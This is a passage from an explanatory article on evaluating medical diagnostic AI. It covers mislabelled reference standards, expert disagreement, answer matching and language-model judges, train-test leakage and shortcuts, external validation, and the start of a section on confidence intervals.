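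Codes are also more reliable for broad groups of diseases than for exact diagnoses. *Diagnostic accuracy in the Swedish national patient register* gives predictive values of 93% for inflammatory bowel disease and 72% for Crohn's disease, one of its subtypes. The values were 96% for dementia of any kind and 64% for Alzheimer's dementia.

If a patient has diabetes but the hospital record has no code for it, a researcher who relies on the codes would mark a network's correct diagnosis as wrong. In *Validating Type 2 Diabetes Diagnoses Across the Madrid Hospital Network*, 94.2% of the diabetes codes were right, but about 226,000 admissions of people with diabetes had no such code.

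Patients' own reports of their diagnosis, which researchers used for the symptom-assessment system SymptomAI, are probably the weakest of the five standards. They repeat any mistake the doctor made, and the patient may also have misunderstood or forgotten the diagnosis.

### The arithmetic of wrong labels

Suppose a test has 100 cases and 10 of the labels are wrong. The table gives the top-one results of three invented models.

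| Model | Cases it gets right | Cases that count as right |
|---|---|---|
| Always names the true disease | 100 | 90 |
| Agrees with every label, including the 10 wrong ones | 90 | 100 |
| Right on 80 of the 90 correctly labelled cases, and agrees with the 10 wrong labels | 80 | 90 |

Suppose a panel of experts labels the test cases and is wrong about one patient in ten. A model that diagnoses every patient correctly scores 90%. A model that repeats all of the panel's mistakes and makes as many of its own also scores 90%, though it is wrong about one patient in five. A model that repeats all of the panel's mistakes and makes no others scores 100%. A model can learn the panel's mistakes when the same kind of expert labels both the training and test cases, as dermatologists did from photographs in the study by Liu and colleagues.

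Wrong labels lower top-five accuracy less than top-one accuracy. A wrong label often names a disease that closely resembles the true one, so a perfect model might rank the true disease first and still include the panel's mistaken diagnosis in its top five. If 10 of 100 cases were mislabelled and the model did this in 6 of them, its top-five accuracy would be 96%, but six of those percentage points would come from listing diseases the patients didn't have.

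Researchers can look for wrong labels without rechecking a whole collection. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to pick out suspicious images in six skin-image collections and asked several dermatologists to confirm the problems. This method works for clear mistakes, but it can't settle cases where competent dermatologists disagree.

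### When the experts disagree

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, use a simple model to show how disagreement among experts affects a score. The correct answer is the majority answer of a panel, and another expert is assumed to match it as often as the panel members do. If that rate is 60%, the expert should score about 60%, and the chance of scoring 80% or more on 100 cases is about 1 in 60,000. If the rate is 90%, the chance of scoring at least 80% is 99%. Random guessing scores 50% on yes-or-no questions, so on a test full of disputed cases, an expert would score little better than guessing.

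One study used 500 chest X-rays labeled by five radiologists, and scored three other radiologists and four AI models against the majority label. The three radiologists' average accuracy was 95% where the panel had been unanimous and 63% where it had split three to two. The comparison with AI also differed between unanimous and split cases. In judging whether the X-ray showed a medical device, such as a tube or a pacemaker, Google's Gemini 3 trailed the radiologists by 26 percentage points on the unanimous cases (72% against 98%) and by 5 points on the split ones (62% against 67%).

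Their enlarged-heart example is less convincing. Gemini 3's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, was almost level with the radiologists' overall but far below theirs on the 162 unanimous X-rays. Only six of those showed an enlarged heart, so a few mistakes could account for the gap.

Elangovan and colleagues also overgeneralize by applying the same ceiling to any classifier. The ceiling holds for a model that behaves like one more panel member, but a model that always chose the more popular answer would do better. If each of five panel members picks that answer 60% of the time, the model would match the majority in 68% of cases, and in more with a larger panel. A model can therefore beat individual experts on disputed cases by predicting the panel's majority answer, without diagnosing the patients any more accurately.

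Ranked lists show a similar pattern. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, 2024) reports top-three accuracy for a skin model and for dermatologists, grouped by how far a three-member panel agreed. On clinicians' photographs, dermatologists scored 92% and the model 82% when the panel was unanimous, but 62% and 63% when all three members disagreed. On patients' photographs, the dermatologists' lead shrank from 23 points to 11.

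#### Images that everyone gets wrong

Experts can disagree because they judge differently or because the image itself is hard to diagnose. For *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026), Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues trained five types of neural network on close-up images of skin lesions and found 823 images that all five got wrong. If each network's errors had fallen on images at random, all five would have missed at most about three of the same images. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then diagnosed 190 of these difficult images and 80 that every network had got right. They were correct on 29.6% of the difficult images and 66.2% of the others. They also agreed less with one another on the difficult images (kappa 0.28, against 0.46 on the others).

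Cino and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to the images, some of which were blurred, and think wrong labels are an unlikely cause. They traced the labels of 254 difficult images and found that biopsies had confirmed 245. That makes simple clerical errors unlikely, but the German results show that pathologists disagree too, and mistaken biopsy labels would tend to collect among the images that every network gets wrong. Still, Cino and colleagues are probably right that the images are the main cause. A pathologist sees tissue that the photograph doesn't show, so even a perfect reader of photographs would score below 100%.

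### Dermatologists and AI models on the same photographs

If dermatologists disagree this much, a model's score means little without a dermatologist's score against the same standard. Dolphin and Knowles published a comparison designed to provide one, *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (September 2026). They used photographs that people had taken of their own skin, each with diagnoses from three US dermatologists. For each of the 78 cases, they held out each dermatologist in turn and used the other two as the reference, which gave 234 comparisons.

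The model could list only as many diagnoses as the one to three the held-out dermatologist had given. This removes the advantage that Google's skin system had over clinicians who gave shorter lists. The results below are for photographs alone.

| | Dermatologist | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any answer is on either colleague's list | 74.4% | 68.4% | 56.8% | 55.1% |
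| First answer is on either colleague's list | 58.1% | 55.1% | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Any answer is on both colleagues' lists | 30.8% | 30.8% | 24.8% | 19.2% |
| First answer is the colleagues' joint first choice | 28.6% | 29.1% | 21.8% | 17.1% |

Dolphin and Knowles conclude that the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was essentially equal to an individual dermatologist on the stricter measures and a few points behind on the looser ones, and the figures support that for this set of cases. But the dermatologists scored only 28.6% on the strictest measure, and a test on which specialists so rarely agree is poor at separating good performers from mediocre ones. If two colleagues have no diagnosis in common, nobody can score on the third measure. That Gemini matched the dermatologists is therefore weaker evidence than it would be on cases where they mostly agreed.

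The 78 cases were also harder than average. The public data combined the three dermatologists' diagnoses in one list, and Dolphin and Knowles could work out where each dermatologist's entries began for only 78 of 318 suitable cases. Those 78 tended to be the more disputed ones. Dolphin and Knowles also tested only cheap and mid-priced models, not the same companies' stronger ones, so the results are a lower limit on what AI could do.

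Adding details such as the patient's age and symptoms improved Claude's results on all four measures and worsened Gemini's on all four. The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether the dermatologists agreed with them. When Gemini rated its confidence in a diagnosis five out of five, at least one of the three dermatologists had listed that diagnosis 67% of the time.

### Scoring against the spread of opinion

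An evaluation can keep the whole spread of expert opinion instead of choosing one label. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) introduces a version of top-k accuracy that does this. The experts' lists are used to generate many plausible rankings of the possible conditions. The model's credit for a case is the share of those rankings whose first condition is among the model's k answers.

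In one case, six dermatologists looked at a dark growth. Five included melanoma among their possible diagnoses, and four included haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels. Model A's three answers included haemangioma but not melanoma, and model B's included both. If the label were haemangioma, both models would get full credit. Under the new method, A gets 0.70 and B gets 1. With a different statistical model of how experts rank conditions, A's credit drops to 0.52. Over the whole test set, a classifier's top-three accuracy could vary by up to four percentage points between the most and least favourable plausible rankings. Google's top-one lead over dermatologists in the earlier study was about the same size.

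Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, scored models on yes-or-no findings using the share of expert votes as the label instead of the majority vote. A majority vote treats an image that 6 of 10 experts call positive the same as one that all 10 call positive. Using the share of votes often changed the ranking of the models, sometimes including first place. Their formulas handle many conditions only by comparing them in pairs or one against all the rest, so they don't directly replace a top-five score.

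Using the spread of expert opinion is fairer than treating a split panel as unanimous, but it doesn't make a disputed case informative. Elangovan and colleagues argue that experts can still score close to chance on such cases, and they recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. This is more useful because readers can see how a model performs where the label is most trustworthy. Neither approach helps when all the experts agree on a wrong answer.

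### Matching the answer to the label

An image classifier chooses from the list of conditions used for the labels, so its answers can be matched automatically. A language model might write "heart attack" where the label is "acute myocardial infarction". An exact text comparison would mark that as wrong, so researchers usually convert both to a standard code first. The most common system is the International Classification of Diseases, tenth revision (ICD-10), in which longer codes are more specific. E78 covers disorders of blood fats, and E78.1 is one of them.

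*Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) defines two levels of matching. An answer is an exact match if its code agrees with the label at the label's own level of detail, so E78.1 matches a label of E78. It is an approximate match if it shares the upper levels of the code, is very similar in meaning to the correct diagnosis, or is on a list of accepted alternatives for the case. The last rule is generous, since an accepted alternative is by definition a reasonable guess that turned out to be wrong. An approximate top-five score can therefore be much higher than an exact one even if the model has not found the disease more often.

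Converting a model's answers to a fixed list of diagnoses also causes errors. Dolphin and Knowles matched the models' answers to a list of 370 skin conditions and counted any name they couldn't match as wrong. Every name from Gemini and GPT-4o-mini had a match, but only 89.4% of Claude's did, because Claude tended to use more specific terms. They estimate that the unmatched names lowered Claude's score on the strictest measure by about five percentage points, which is most of its seven-point gap to Gemini.

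#### Partial credit along a disease hierarchy

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *H-DDx*, propose giving partial credit according to how close two diseases are in ICD-10. The classification is a tree with four levels, which run from chapters (such as respiratory diseases) through sections and categories to subcategories. Their method has three steps:

1. Software finds the 15 ICD-10 entries closest in meaning to each written diagnosis, and a language model picks the best. On 101 diagnoses that clinicians had coded by hand, this was right 93.1% of the time.
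2. For each patient, the program adds every higher level to each code. One set of codes, C, comes from the reference diagnoses and another, P, from the model's answers.
3. Precision is the share of P that is also in C, and recall is the share of C that is also in P. After averaging each over all patients, the final score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the reference is a form of influenza with the code J11.1. Its set has four members: J11.1, the category J11, the section on influenza and pneumonia, and the respiratory chapter. The set for an answer of viral pneumonia (J12) has three members and shares two of them, the section and the chapter, with the reference set. Precision is 2/3, recall is 2/4 and the score is 0.57. An answer of migraine shares no members and scores 0. Top-one accuracy would give both answers 0.

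Lim and colleagues scored 22 language models on 730 artificial patient records, using both top-five accuracy and the new measure. Claude Sonnet 4 came first on both. On the new measure, MediPhi, a small model with medical training, rose from 20th to 2nd, while Qwen3-235B fell ten places. Lim and colleagues conclude that ordinary accuracy undervalues specialised medical models. The evidence for this is thin, because MedGemma, another medical model, rose only one place. Also, all 22 scores on the new measure were between 0.29 and 0.37, so small differences could move a model many places.

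The change in ranking is also hard to interpret because H-DDx compares the model's list with a reference list of plausible diseases, while top-five accuracy compares it with the patient's one true disease. For a patient with bronchiectasis, a lasting widening of the airways, GPT-4o named the disease and scored 0.21, while MediPhi missed it and scored 0.57. MediPhi did well mainly because the reference list also included bronchitis, tuberculosis and lung cancer. Some of its rise in the ranking may therefore have come from the longer list of targets, and little from credit for near misses.

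### Language models as judges

Many researchers now use a language model to judge whether a listed diagnosis matches the correct one. The judge receives the two diagnoses and answers yes or no for each entry in the list. Lim and colleagues used GPT-4o this way for their top-five scores. They asked it only whether the predicted diagnosis was correct, without specifying how close an answer had to be. In one case, MedGemma's list counted as a miss even though it included "rib fracture" and the label was "spontaneous rib fracture".

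Researchers usually check the judge by comparing a sample of its decisions with a person's. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), a clinician evaluated several GPT-5.1 judges, including one that found the position of a diagnosis in a list. Each had a precision of at least 0.95 and a recall of at least 0.96. In *EarlyDx* (2026), a test of diagnoses for emergency patients, a second language model counted the same number of matching diagnoses as the first judge in 89.7% of 6,975 cases, and a manual review of 100 cases confirmed the first judge's count in 94. The manual review is the stronger check, because two language models can make the same mistake.

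Even a low error rate in the judge can raise top-five accuracy, because the judge has five chances per list to accept a wrong answer. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 3% of incorrect entries, independently of one another. About 14% (1 − 0.97⁵) of the lists that don't contain the right diagnosis would then count as correct, and a model with a true top-five accuracy of 80% would score about 83%. Researchers should therefore check the judge on whole lists, especially those where every entry is wrong.

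A judge that is reliable on one task is not necessarily reliable on another. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found that language-model judges agreed moderately to strongly with experts in many settings, but that agreement varied widely between tasks, scoring rules and models. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and recommends checking a judge separately on each criterion. Deciding whether two disease names mean the same thing is one of the easier tasks, so a judge that does it well may still be unreliable at rating whether a treatment is safe.

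### How strict the match should be

Some leniency is reasonable in the rib fracture case because the missing word would hardly change a doctor's next step. Label quality is another reason for leniency. If only 72% of Crohn's disease codes are right but 93% of inflammatory bowel disease codes are, a test that uses those codes can judge the broader answer much more reliably than the narrower one.

With strict matching, two research teams scoring the same answers will get the same result. Strict matching also preserves distinctions that matter for treatment. Dolphin and Knowles regret that their scoring gave no credit for confusing four kinds of tinea, which they describe as differing only by body site. Three of them do, but tinea versicolor is caused by a different kind of fungus, and terbinafine tablets, a common treatment for the others, don't work against it. Full credit for "some kind of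 tinea" would hide a mistake that could leave the patient with the wrong medicine.

Partial credit based on a disease hierarchy doesn't reflect the harm of a wrong answer, because the hierarchy groups diseases by organ or cause. ICD-10 puts melanoma and harmless moles in the same chapter, on tumours, so under the H-DDx formula an answer of "mole" for a melanoma would get about a third of a point. Confusing eczema with ringworm is usually far less dangerous, but would get nothing because they are in different chapters. Partial credit would suit medicine better if clinicians decided, before seeing any model's answers, which confusions would leave the patient's care unchanged. Until they have done this for a given set of conditions, it is safer to report the exact score as the main result, with the lenient score beside it.

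## Keeping test cases separate from training

Even with correct labels and careful matching, a score is too high if the model has already processed the test cases or very similar ones. Researchers call this leakage, meaning that information about the test cases reached the model during its development. Developers' first protection against it is how they divide their cases.

### Four ways to divide the cases

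| Split | Method | Problems it can reveal | Problems it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| By image | Random images go to the test set | Memorising single images | Recognising patients, and everything below |
| By patient | All of a patient's images go to the same side | Relying on features of individual patients | Relying on one hospital's equipment or habits |
| By date | Earlier cases are for training, later ones for testing | Failing when equipment, patients or practice change | Recognising patients who return, and relying on local habits that haven't changed |
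| By hospital | At least one hospital supplies only test cases | Relying on one hospital's equipment, habits or patients | Relying on habits that the hospitals share |

External validation means testing a network on patients from a hospital, region or period that supplied no training data, while internal validation uses cases from the same source as the training data.

A split by date is stronger than a split by patient only if the developers also remove returning patients. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) points out that someone with an early scan and a late one can end up in both the training and test sets, and that 3D scans are distinctive enough to identify a person almost like a fingerprint. Some public collections have shifted dates to protect privacy, so they can't be split by date.

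Patients often supply several images that nobody thinks of as repeats. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) notes that a random split of eye photographs can put a patient's left eye in the training set and the right eye in the test set. Dentists also take a series of X-rays of one mouth. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of networks that read dental X-rays, found that only 4 of 16 publications confirmed that they split their data by patient. It advises editors to treat an unstated split as a warning sign.

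Some collections have no patient identifiers. For these, *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) keeps near-identical images together. Two dissimilar images of one patient can still end up with one in the training set and the other in the test set, so the paper also includes a check that excludes the test cases that most resemble a training image.

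### How a split by image lets a network recognise patients

For example, a public collection of brain MRI scans has 3,064 slices (cross-sections of the head) from 233 patients, about 13 per patient. Every patient has one of three types of tumour.

1. A developer puts a random 80% of the slices in the training set and 20% in the test set. If a patient has 13 slices and one is in the test set, the chance that none of the other 12 is in training is 0.2¹², or about four in a billion.
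2. The network trains on about ten slices from this patient, all with the label "glioma". Training strengthens any feature that helps to predict the label, which can include the shape of the skull and the brightness of the scan.
3. The patient's test slice shows the same skull at the same brightness.
4. The network's answer is "glioma", which counts as correct even if the network couldn't recognise a glioma in a new patient.

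Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, measured the effect on this collection. They trained four types of network under both splits, keeping the number of images and the mix of tumours the same, and tested on each fifth of the slices in turn. The scores are average top-one sensitivity.

| Network | Split by patient | Split by image | Difference (points) |
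|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 93.9% | 98.2% | 4.3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.5% | 97.1% | 4.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 92.5% | 96.7% | 4.2 |
| DenseNet121 | 94.6% | 97.7% | 3.2 |

ResNet50's average error rate is 6.1% when the images are split by patient and 1.8% when they are split individually. Someone who relied on the lower figure would expect fewer than a third of the mistakes the network makes on new patients. Splitting by image also made the networks' probabilities look more trustworthy than they were. DenseNet121 was best under one split and ResNet50 under the other, but this reversal didn't recur when Li and Oluwadare repeated the experiment with new random splits.

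They also tested whether the networks were recognising patients. They kept the test slices fixed and replaced some training slices, either with other slices from the test patients or with slices from different patients who had the same type of tumour. Slices from the test patients tended to help more, but only one of five planned comparisons was statistically clear, and the benefit didn't grow steadily as more test patients appeared in training. It is therefore fairly certain that splitting by image gives higher scores, but less certain how much of the difference comes from recognising individual patients.

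The effect can be much larger for other diseases. *Eye-Specific Supervision* cites a study by Yağış and colleagues in which randomly splitting brain MRI slices inflated accuracy by 29% to 55% for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. The effect is probably larger because the signs of these diseases are subtle, while a tumour is often plainly visible in a slice, so a network gains more from recognising the patient. *More slices, less truth* reports that papers with random test images usually give accuracies above 95%, compared with 60% to 90% for papers that separate patients. This is weaker evidence because the papers also differ in other ways.

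### Duplicate images

The same image can also appear in both the training and test sets. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) checked three public collections of brain scans, which partly reuse the slices described above. In the most widely used one, 460 of the 1,600 official test images (28.8%) were nearly identical to training images. In another, 88 of 394 test images (22.3%) were exact copies of training images.

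They then trained nine types of network on the first collection and scored each one with and without the 460 duplicates. Removing the duplicates raised the scores by 0.9 percentage points on average, when it should have lowered them. The best network scored 95.0% both times. Vangala and colleagues conclude that the networks weren't memorising individual images.

That is plausible but not proven, because the duplicates may have been harder than the other images, which could have cancelled out any benefit from memorising them. The researchers tested this with two models that had not trained on the collection. A biomedical model was 3.5 points more accurate on the duplicates and a general-purpose model was 10.1 points less accurate, so the test did not settle whether the duplicates were harder. A stronger experiment would retrain the networks without the training copies of these images and score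 both versions of each network on the same images.

Removing duplicate images also does not stop the same patients from appearing in both the training and test sets. Vangala and colleagues could trace 201 test images to a source with patient identifiers, and 192 of them (95.5%) came from a patient who was also in the training set. Together with Li and Oluwadare's results, this suggests that patient overlap raises accuracy on these brain scans by a few points and that duplicates add little or nothing.

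Overlap mattered more in a collection of retinal scans examined in *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification*. The training and test sets overlapped by 92% in the collection's second version and not at all in its third. Papers that used the official split of the earlier versions reported accuracies above 95%, but results on the third version were much lower.

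Finding duplicates takes care because medical images of the same body part look alike. Vangala and colleagues used a standard method that reduces each image to a short code and compares the codes. It flagged 93% of the test images as duplicates in a chest X-ray collection they had included because it had none. They switched to comparing the images pixel by pixel at low resolution.

### Processing the images before the split

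Developers often add rotated, recoloured or otherwise altered copies of their training images so that the network learns to ignore such differences. If they make the copies before splitting the images into training and test sets, versions of one image can end up in both. *Conventional machine learning and deep learning in Alzheimer's disease diagnosis using neuroimaging* calls this a "late split".

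Versions of the same image may have ended up in both the training and tuning sets in a study of soft-tissue tumours under the microscope. Yeung and Cheng (2022), in *Artificial intelligence significantly improves the diagnostic accuracy of deep myxoid soft tissue lesions*, made five copies of each image with different colour balances. They divided 149,130 images from one hospital into 90% for training and 10% for tuning. That total is exactly six times 24,855, which suggests that it already included the copies. If so, and if the division was random, all but about one in 100,000 tuning images would have had another version of the same image in the training set.

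Yeung and Cheng's better network scored 99.6% on the tuning images and 97.0% on images from a second hospital, while their other network fell from 99.4% to 93.8%. They sensibly based their main result on the second hospital's images, which this kind of leakage can't affect. The drops don't measure the effect of leakage alone, because the hospital changed as well.

Test cases also influence the model if developers look at all the cases when they decide which blood tests to include or how to fill in missing values. Developers can avoid this by splitting the data first and making every such decision using only the training cases.

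### Choosing the best of many models

Even when no test case appears in the training data, a team can overstate accuracy by using the test set instead of the tuning set to choose among many models, then reporting the best score. Suppose 20 models all have a true top-one accuracy of 80%. On 500 test cases, chance gives their scores a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. If the scores are independent, the best of the 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the true value, so the team would report about 83.3%. It would report about 87.5% with 100 test cases and about 81.1% with 5,000.

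Different versions of a network tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the gain. If their scores have a correlation of 0.75, the gain is half as large as it would be if the scores were uncorrelated. Even so, a gain of one or two points is enough to change which model appears best. The same thing can happen when many teams compete on one public test set and readers notice only the winner.

Li and Oluwadare avoided the problem without a tuning set by fixing the length of training in advance and scoring the final version of every network, so they did not have to choose among versions. For the erased-lesion study, the researchers added two new sets, of 76 and 316 cases, and scored no model on them until their own was final.

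### Published cases in a language model's training data

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a large amount of text, much of it from the web. A published case report gives the patient's history and later the diagnosis. If the report is in the training text, the model may learn to continue that history with that diagnosis. A researcher who then uses the report as a test case may be measuring the model's memory. Splitting by patient doesn't help, because the researcher has no control over what the model's developer used for training.

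Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found that models answered medical image questions more accurately when the prompt included the test's name. They suggest that the models had learned the test's typical patterns and perhaps some of its questions, since the training and test parts are often both public. These two explanations are hard to separate, and the gain doesn't show how much memorised cases add to a diagnostic score.

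Researchers can reduce the risk that test cases were in the training data by using unpublished hospital records, or cases published after the model's training data ends. Asadi and colleagues took a similar precaution in another experiment by choosing a model released a year before the test they used. A later publication date isn't enough if the model can search the web during the test, because it may find the case report.

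### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the diagnosis in a particular collection but has no medical connection with the diagnosis. Rulers in skin photographs are a common example. They can predict the diagnosis because doctors may be more likely to measure a lesion that worries them.

Suppose a clinic has photographs of 200 melanomas and 800 harmless moles, and a ruler appears in 80% of the melanoma photographs and 10% of the others. A program that labels a photograph "melanoma" whenever it shows a ruler, and "harmless" otherwise, would correctly classify 160 melanomas and 720 moles, an accuracy of 88%. It would score about the same on held-out patients from that clinic, however carefully the developers separated the patients, because the doctors used rulers in the same way for training and held-out patients. At a second clinic, where rulers appear in half of the melanoma photographs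 and half of the others, its accuracy would be 50%.

Vangala and colleagues found that in the main brain-scan collection, the images without tumours came from a different source than those with tumours. They trained a simple program on file details such as image dimensions and file size, without access to the pictures. It separated tumour from no tumour with an average sensitivity of 95.9%, compared with 96.5% to 98.9% for the eight standard networks. The networks never received the file details, so this doesn't prove that they used the source as a shortcut. But sources can also leave traces in the picture itself, so a high score on this collection can't show whether a network recognises tumours or sources.

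The chest X-ray collection shows even more clearly why held-out cases can mislead. When the researchers trained the file-details program on part of the official training set and tested it on the rest, it scored 99.2%. On the official test set it scored 49.6%, no better than chance. Both tests used held-out images, but the link between file details and disease existed only in the training set.

Written questions contain shortcuts as well. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on questions from a large chest X-ray test, with the X-rays removed. On the held-out questions, it beat every leading image-reading model they compared it with, and the average radiologist by more than 10%. The held-out questions came from the same source as the training questions, so they presumably had the same patterns of wording and typical wrong options.

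Researchers can look for shortcuts by removing what should matter and checking whether the score falls. Vangala and colleagues recommend always reporting the score of a program given only the file details, which takes minutes to compute. In the erased-lesion study, researchers removed the lesion from 219 medical images and compared the models' answers with those for the originals and for copies with a control edit. The study's title says that the models' answers persisted after the lesion was erased.

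### The June 2026 stress tests

Researchers at Microsoft applied this approach more broadly in *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. The figures here come from the preprint, *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested multimodal models, which accept both text and images, on multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question pairs a short case description with one or more images.

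The table shows accuracy before and after three of the changes. The first column covers 743 NEJM questions, and the second covers 175 that clinicians agreed no one could answer without the image. The third covers 40 questions where the researchers swapped the image for one that matched a wrong option, making that option the correct answer.

| Model | Image removed, 743 questions | Image removed, 175 questions that need it | Image swapped, 40 questions |
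|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% → 67.6% | 66.3% → 37.7% | 83.3% → 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% → 65.0% | 67.4% → 37.1% | 80.8% → 47.5% |
| o3 | 80.9% → 67.0% | 61.7% → 37.7% | 76.7% → 52.5% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% → 66.5% | 58.9% → 33.7% | 71.7% → 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% → 37.3% | 46.3% → 3.4% | 36.7% → 41.7% |

A good written history can be enough for a diagnosis, so the first column isn't necessarily a sign of trouble. GPT-5 lost less than four points on the *JAMA* questions without the images. The second column is more worrying because four of the models scored 34% to 38% without images on questions that supposedly required them, while random guessing among five options would score 20%. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually refused to answer, which is what a doctor would want.

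Gu and colleagues then replaced the wrong options in these 175 questions with options from unrelated questions. Once all four wrong options had changed, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, which is no better than guessing. This is the study's strongest evidence of a shortcut. GPT-5 may have memorised some of the published questions or learned how question writers choose wrong answers. With the image, its accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, as one would expect when the wrong options are easier to rule out.

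Changing the order of the answer options gave weaker evidence. Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, a difference of ten questions. With the images, it rose by 4.6 points, or eight questions. The researchers attribute the rise partly to random variation, which could also explain the drop.

Gu and colleagues interpret the third column as a sign that models rely on learned links between images and answers. The large drops show a weakness, but they also show that the models used the images. If GPT-5 had ignored the swap and repeated its earlier answers, it could have been right on at most the 16.7% of questions it originally got wrong. It scored 51.7%, so it must have changed many answers to fit the new images. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret.

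The models in the study were already old when the journal published it, so its figures may not be a good guide to current models, especially as GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o on the questions that need the image. But Asadi and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on six other tests and found that they kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images. Some of that is guessing, since a model that scores 60% with images on a four-option test would keep 42% of its accuracy by choosing at random. The rest mostly reflects a problem with the questions, which a better model won't fix. If the text gives away the answer, a stronger model will probably be even better at finding it.

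### What happens at new hospitals

External validation can reveal many of these problems at once, because the network hasn't seen the patients before and shortcuts learned at one hospital often fail at another. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a systematic review of deep-learning studies with external validation, in which most models did worse on the external data. In almost a quarter of the studies, the score fell by more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

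A more recent systematic review, *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), covers networks that identify standard views of a fetus. In 27 studies (35%), the network was tested at a centre that had supplied no training data. Accuracy there fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points, with the middle half of the drops between 3.1 and 11.8 points. The drops may be larger for networks in the other 65%, since teams that expect a poor result have less reason to run the test.

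Some networks do about as well on outside data as on internal data. In *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, one that read MRI scans scored 96.4% internally and 98.2% at a hospital in Jammu, India. But the area under the curve (AUC) of a network that analysed voices fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on recordings from other groups. AUC is the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so guessing would give 0.5. In *Machine learning in neuroimaging for predicting H3K27M mutations in diffuse midline gliomas*, a review of networks that predict a tumour mutation from MRI, the pooled AUC was 0.91 internally and 0.88 externally, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

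*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes chest X-ray networks trained on each of four large collections and tested on the others. Those trained on PadChest lost 0.2 to 0.3 in AUC on two of the other collections. Some of the drop in any external test can come from a different mix of conditions.

Data labeled "external" also needs to be checked for overlap with the training set. Vangala and colleagues found that 82.9% of the images in one brain-scan collection also appear in another, though researchers use the two as separate datasets. A team that trained on the larger collection and tested on the smaller would mostly be testing on training images. After Vangala's group removed the overlap, 559 of 3,264 images were left, and the nine networks scored an average of 3.0 points lower on them than on the official test.

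#### A large external test of a skin-tumour network

In *Assessment of deep neural networks for the diagnosis of benign and malignant skin neoplasms* (2020), Han, Moon and colleagues took a network trained on photographs from one Seoul hospital and from websites, and tested it unchanged on 10,426 biopsied cases from another hospital. Its AUC for telling cancer from harmless growths was 0.863 in this external test, only slightly below the 0.896 from an earlier internal test of 386 cases.

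The exact diagnosis was much harder. On 1,320 of the cases, covering 31 conditions, the results were:

| | Top-one | Top-three |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors who had examined the patient | 68.1% | 77.3% |
| Network, photographs only | 49.5% | 69.5% |
| Dermatologists, photographs only | 37.7% | 53.4% |

The network did better than dermatologists who had only the photographs, but much worse than the doctors who had met the patients. A comparison based on photographs alone would have missed the second result. The internal test covered only nine conditions, so it gave little indication of how often the network would name the right condition among dozens.

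The network could choose from 178 conditions. When Han and colleagues limited its answers to the 32 in their full test of exact diagnoses, its top-three accuracy rose above that of the examining doctors. A clinic couldn't do the same, because nobody there knows in advance which conditions its patients will have. The restriction is a form of leakage because it gives the network information about the test set.

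Newer networks have done better on skin lesions. HealthDay's *Performance of AI Human Readers Compared for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* describes a 2026 comparison in which an older type of network averaged 56.7%, a newer image model 72.2%, and doctors with more than ten years' experience 74.2%.

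## How much of the score is chance: confidence intervals and sample size

The newer skin network in that comparison trailed experienced doctors by two percentage points. A gap that small could reflect a real difference in skill or chance in which patients were tested. Top-k accuracy is a proportion measured on a sample of patients, so the same network would score somewhat differently on a second sample from the same clinic.

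If the cases are independent and the network's true accuracy is p, its score on n cases has a standard error of √(p(1 − p) / n). This is the typical distance between the score and the true accuracy. For a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 12.6 percentage points with 10 cases, 4 with 100 and 1.3 with 1,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases.

### The Wald and Wilson intervals

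A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The simplest method is the Wald interval, where p̂ is the observed score:

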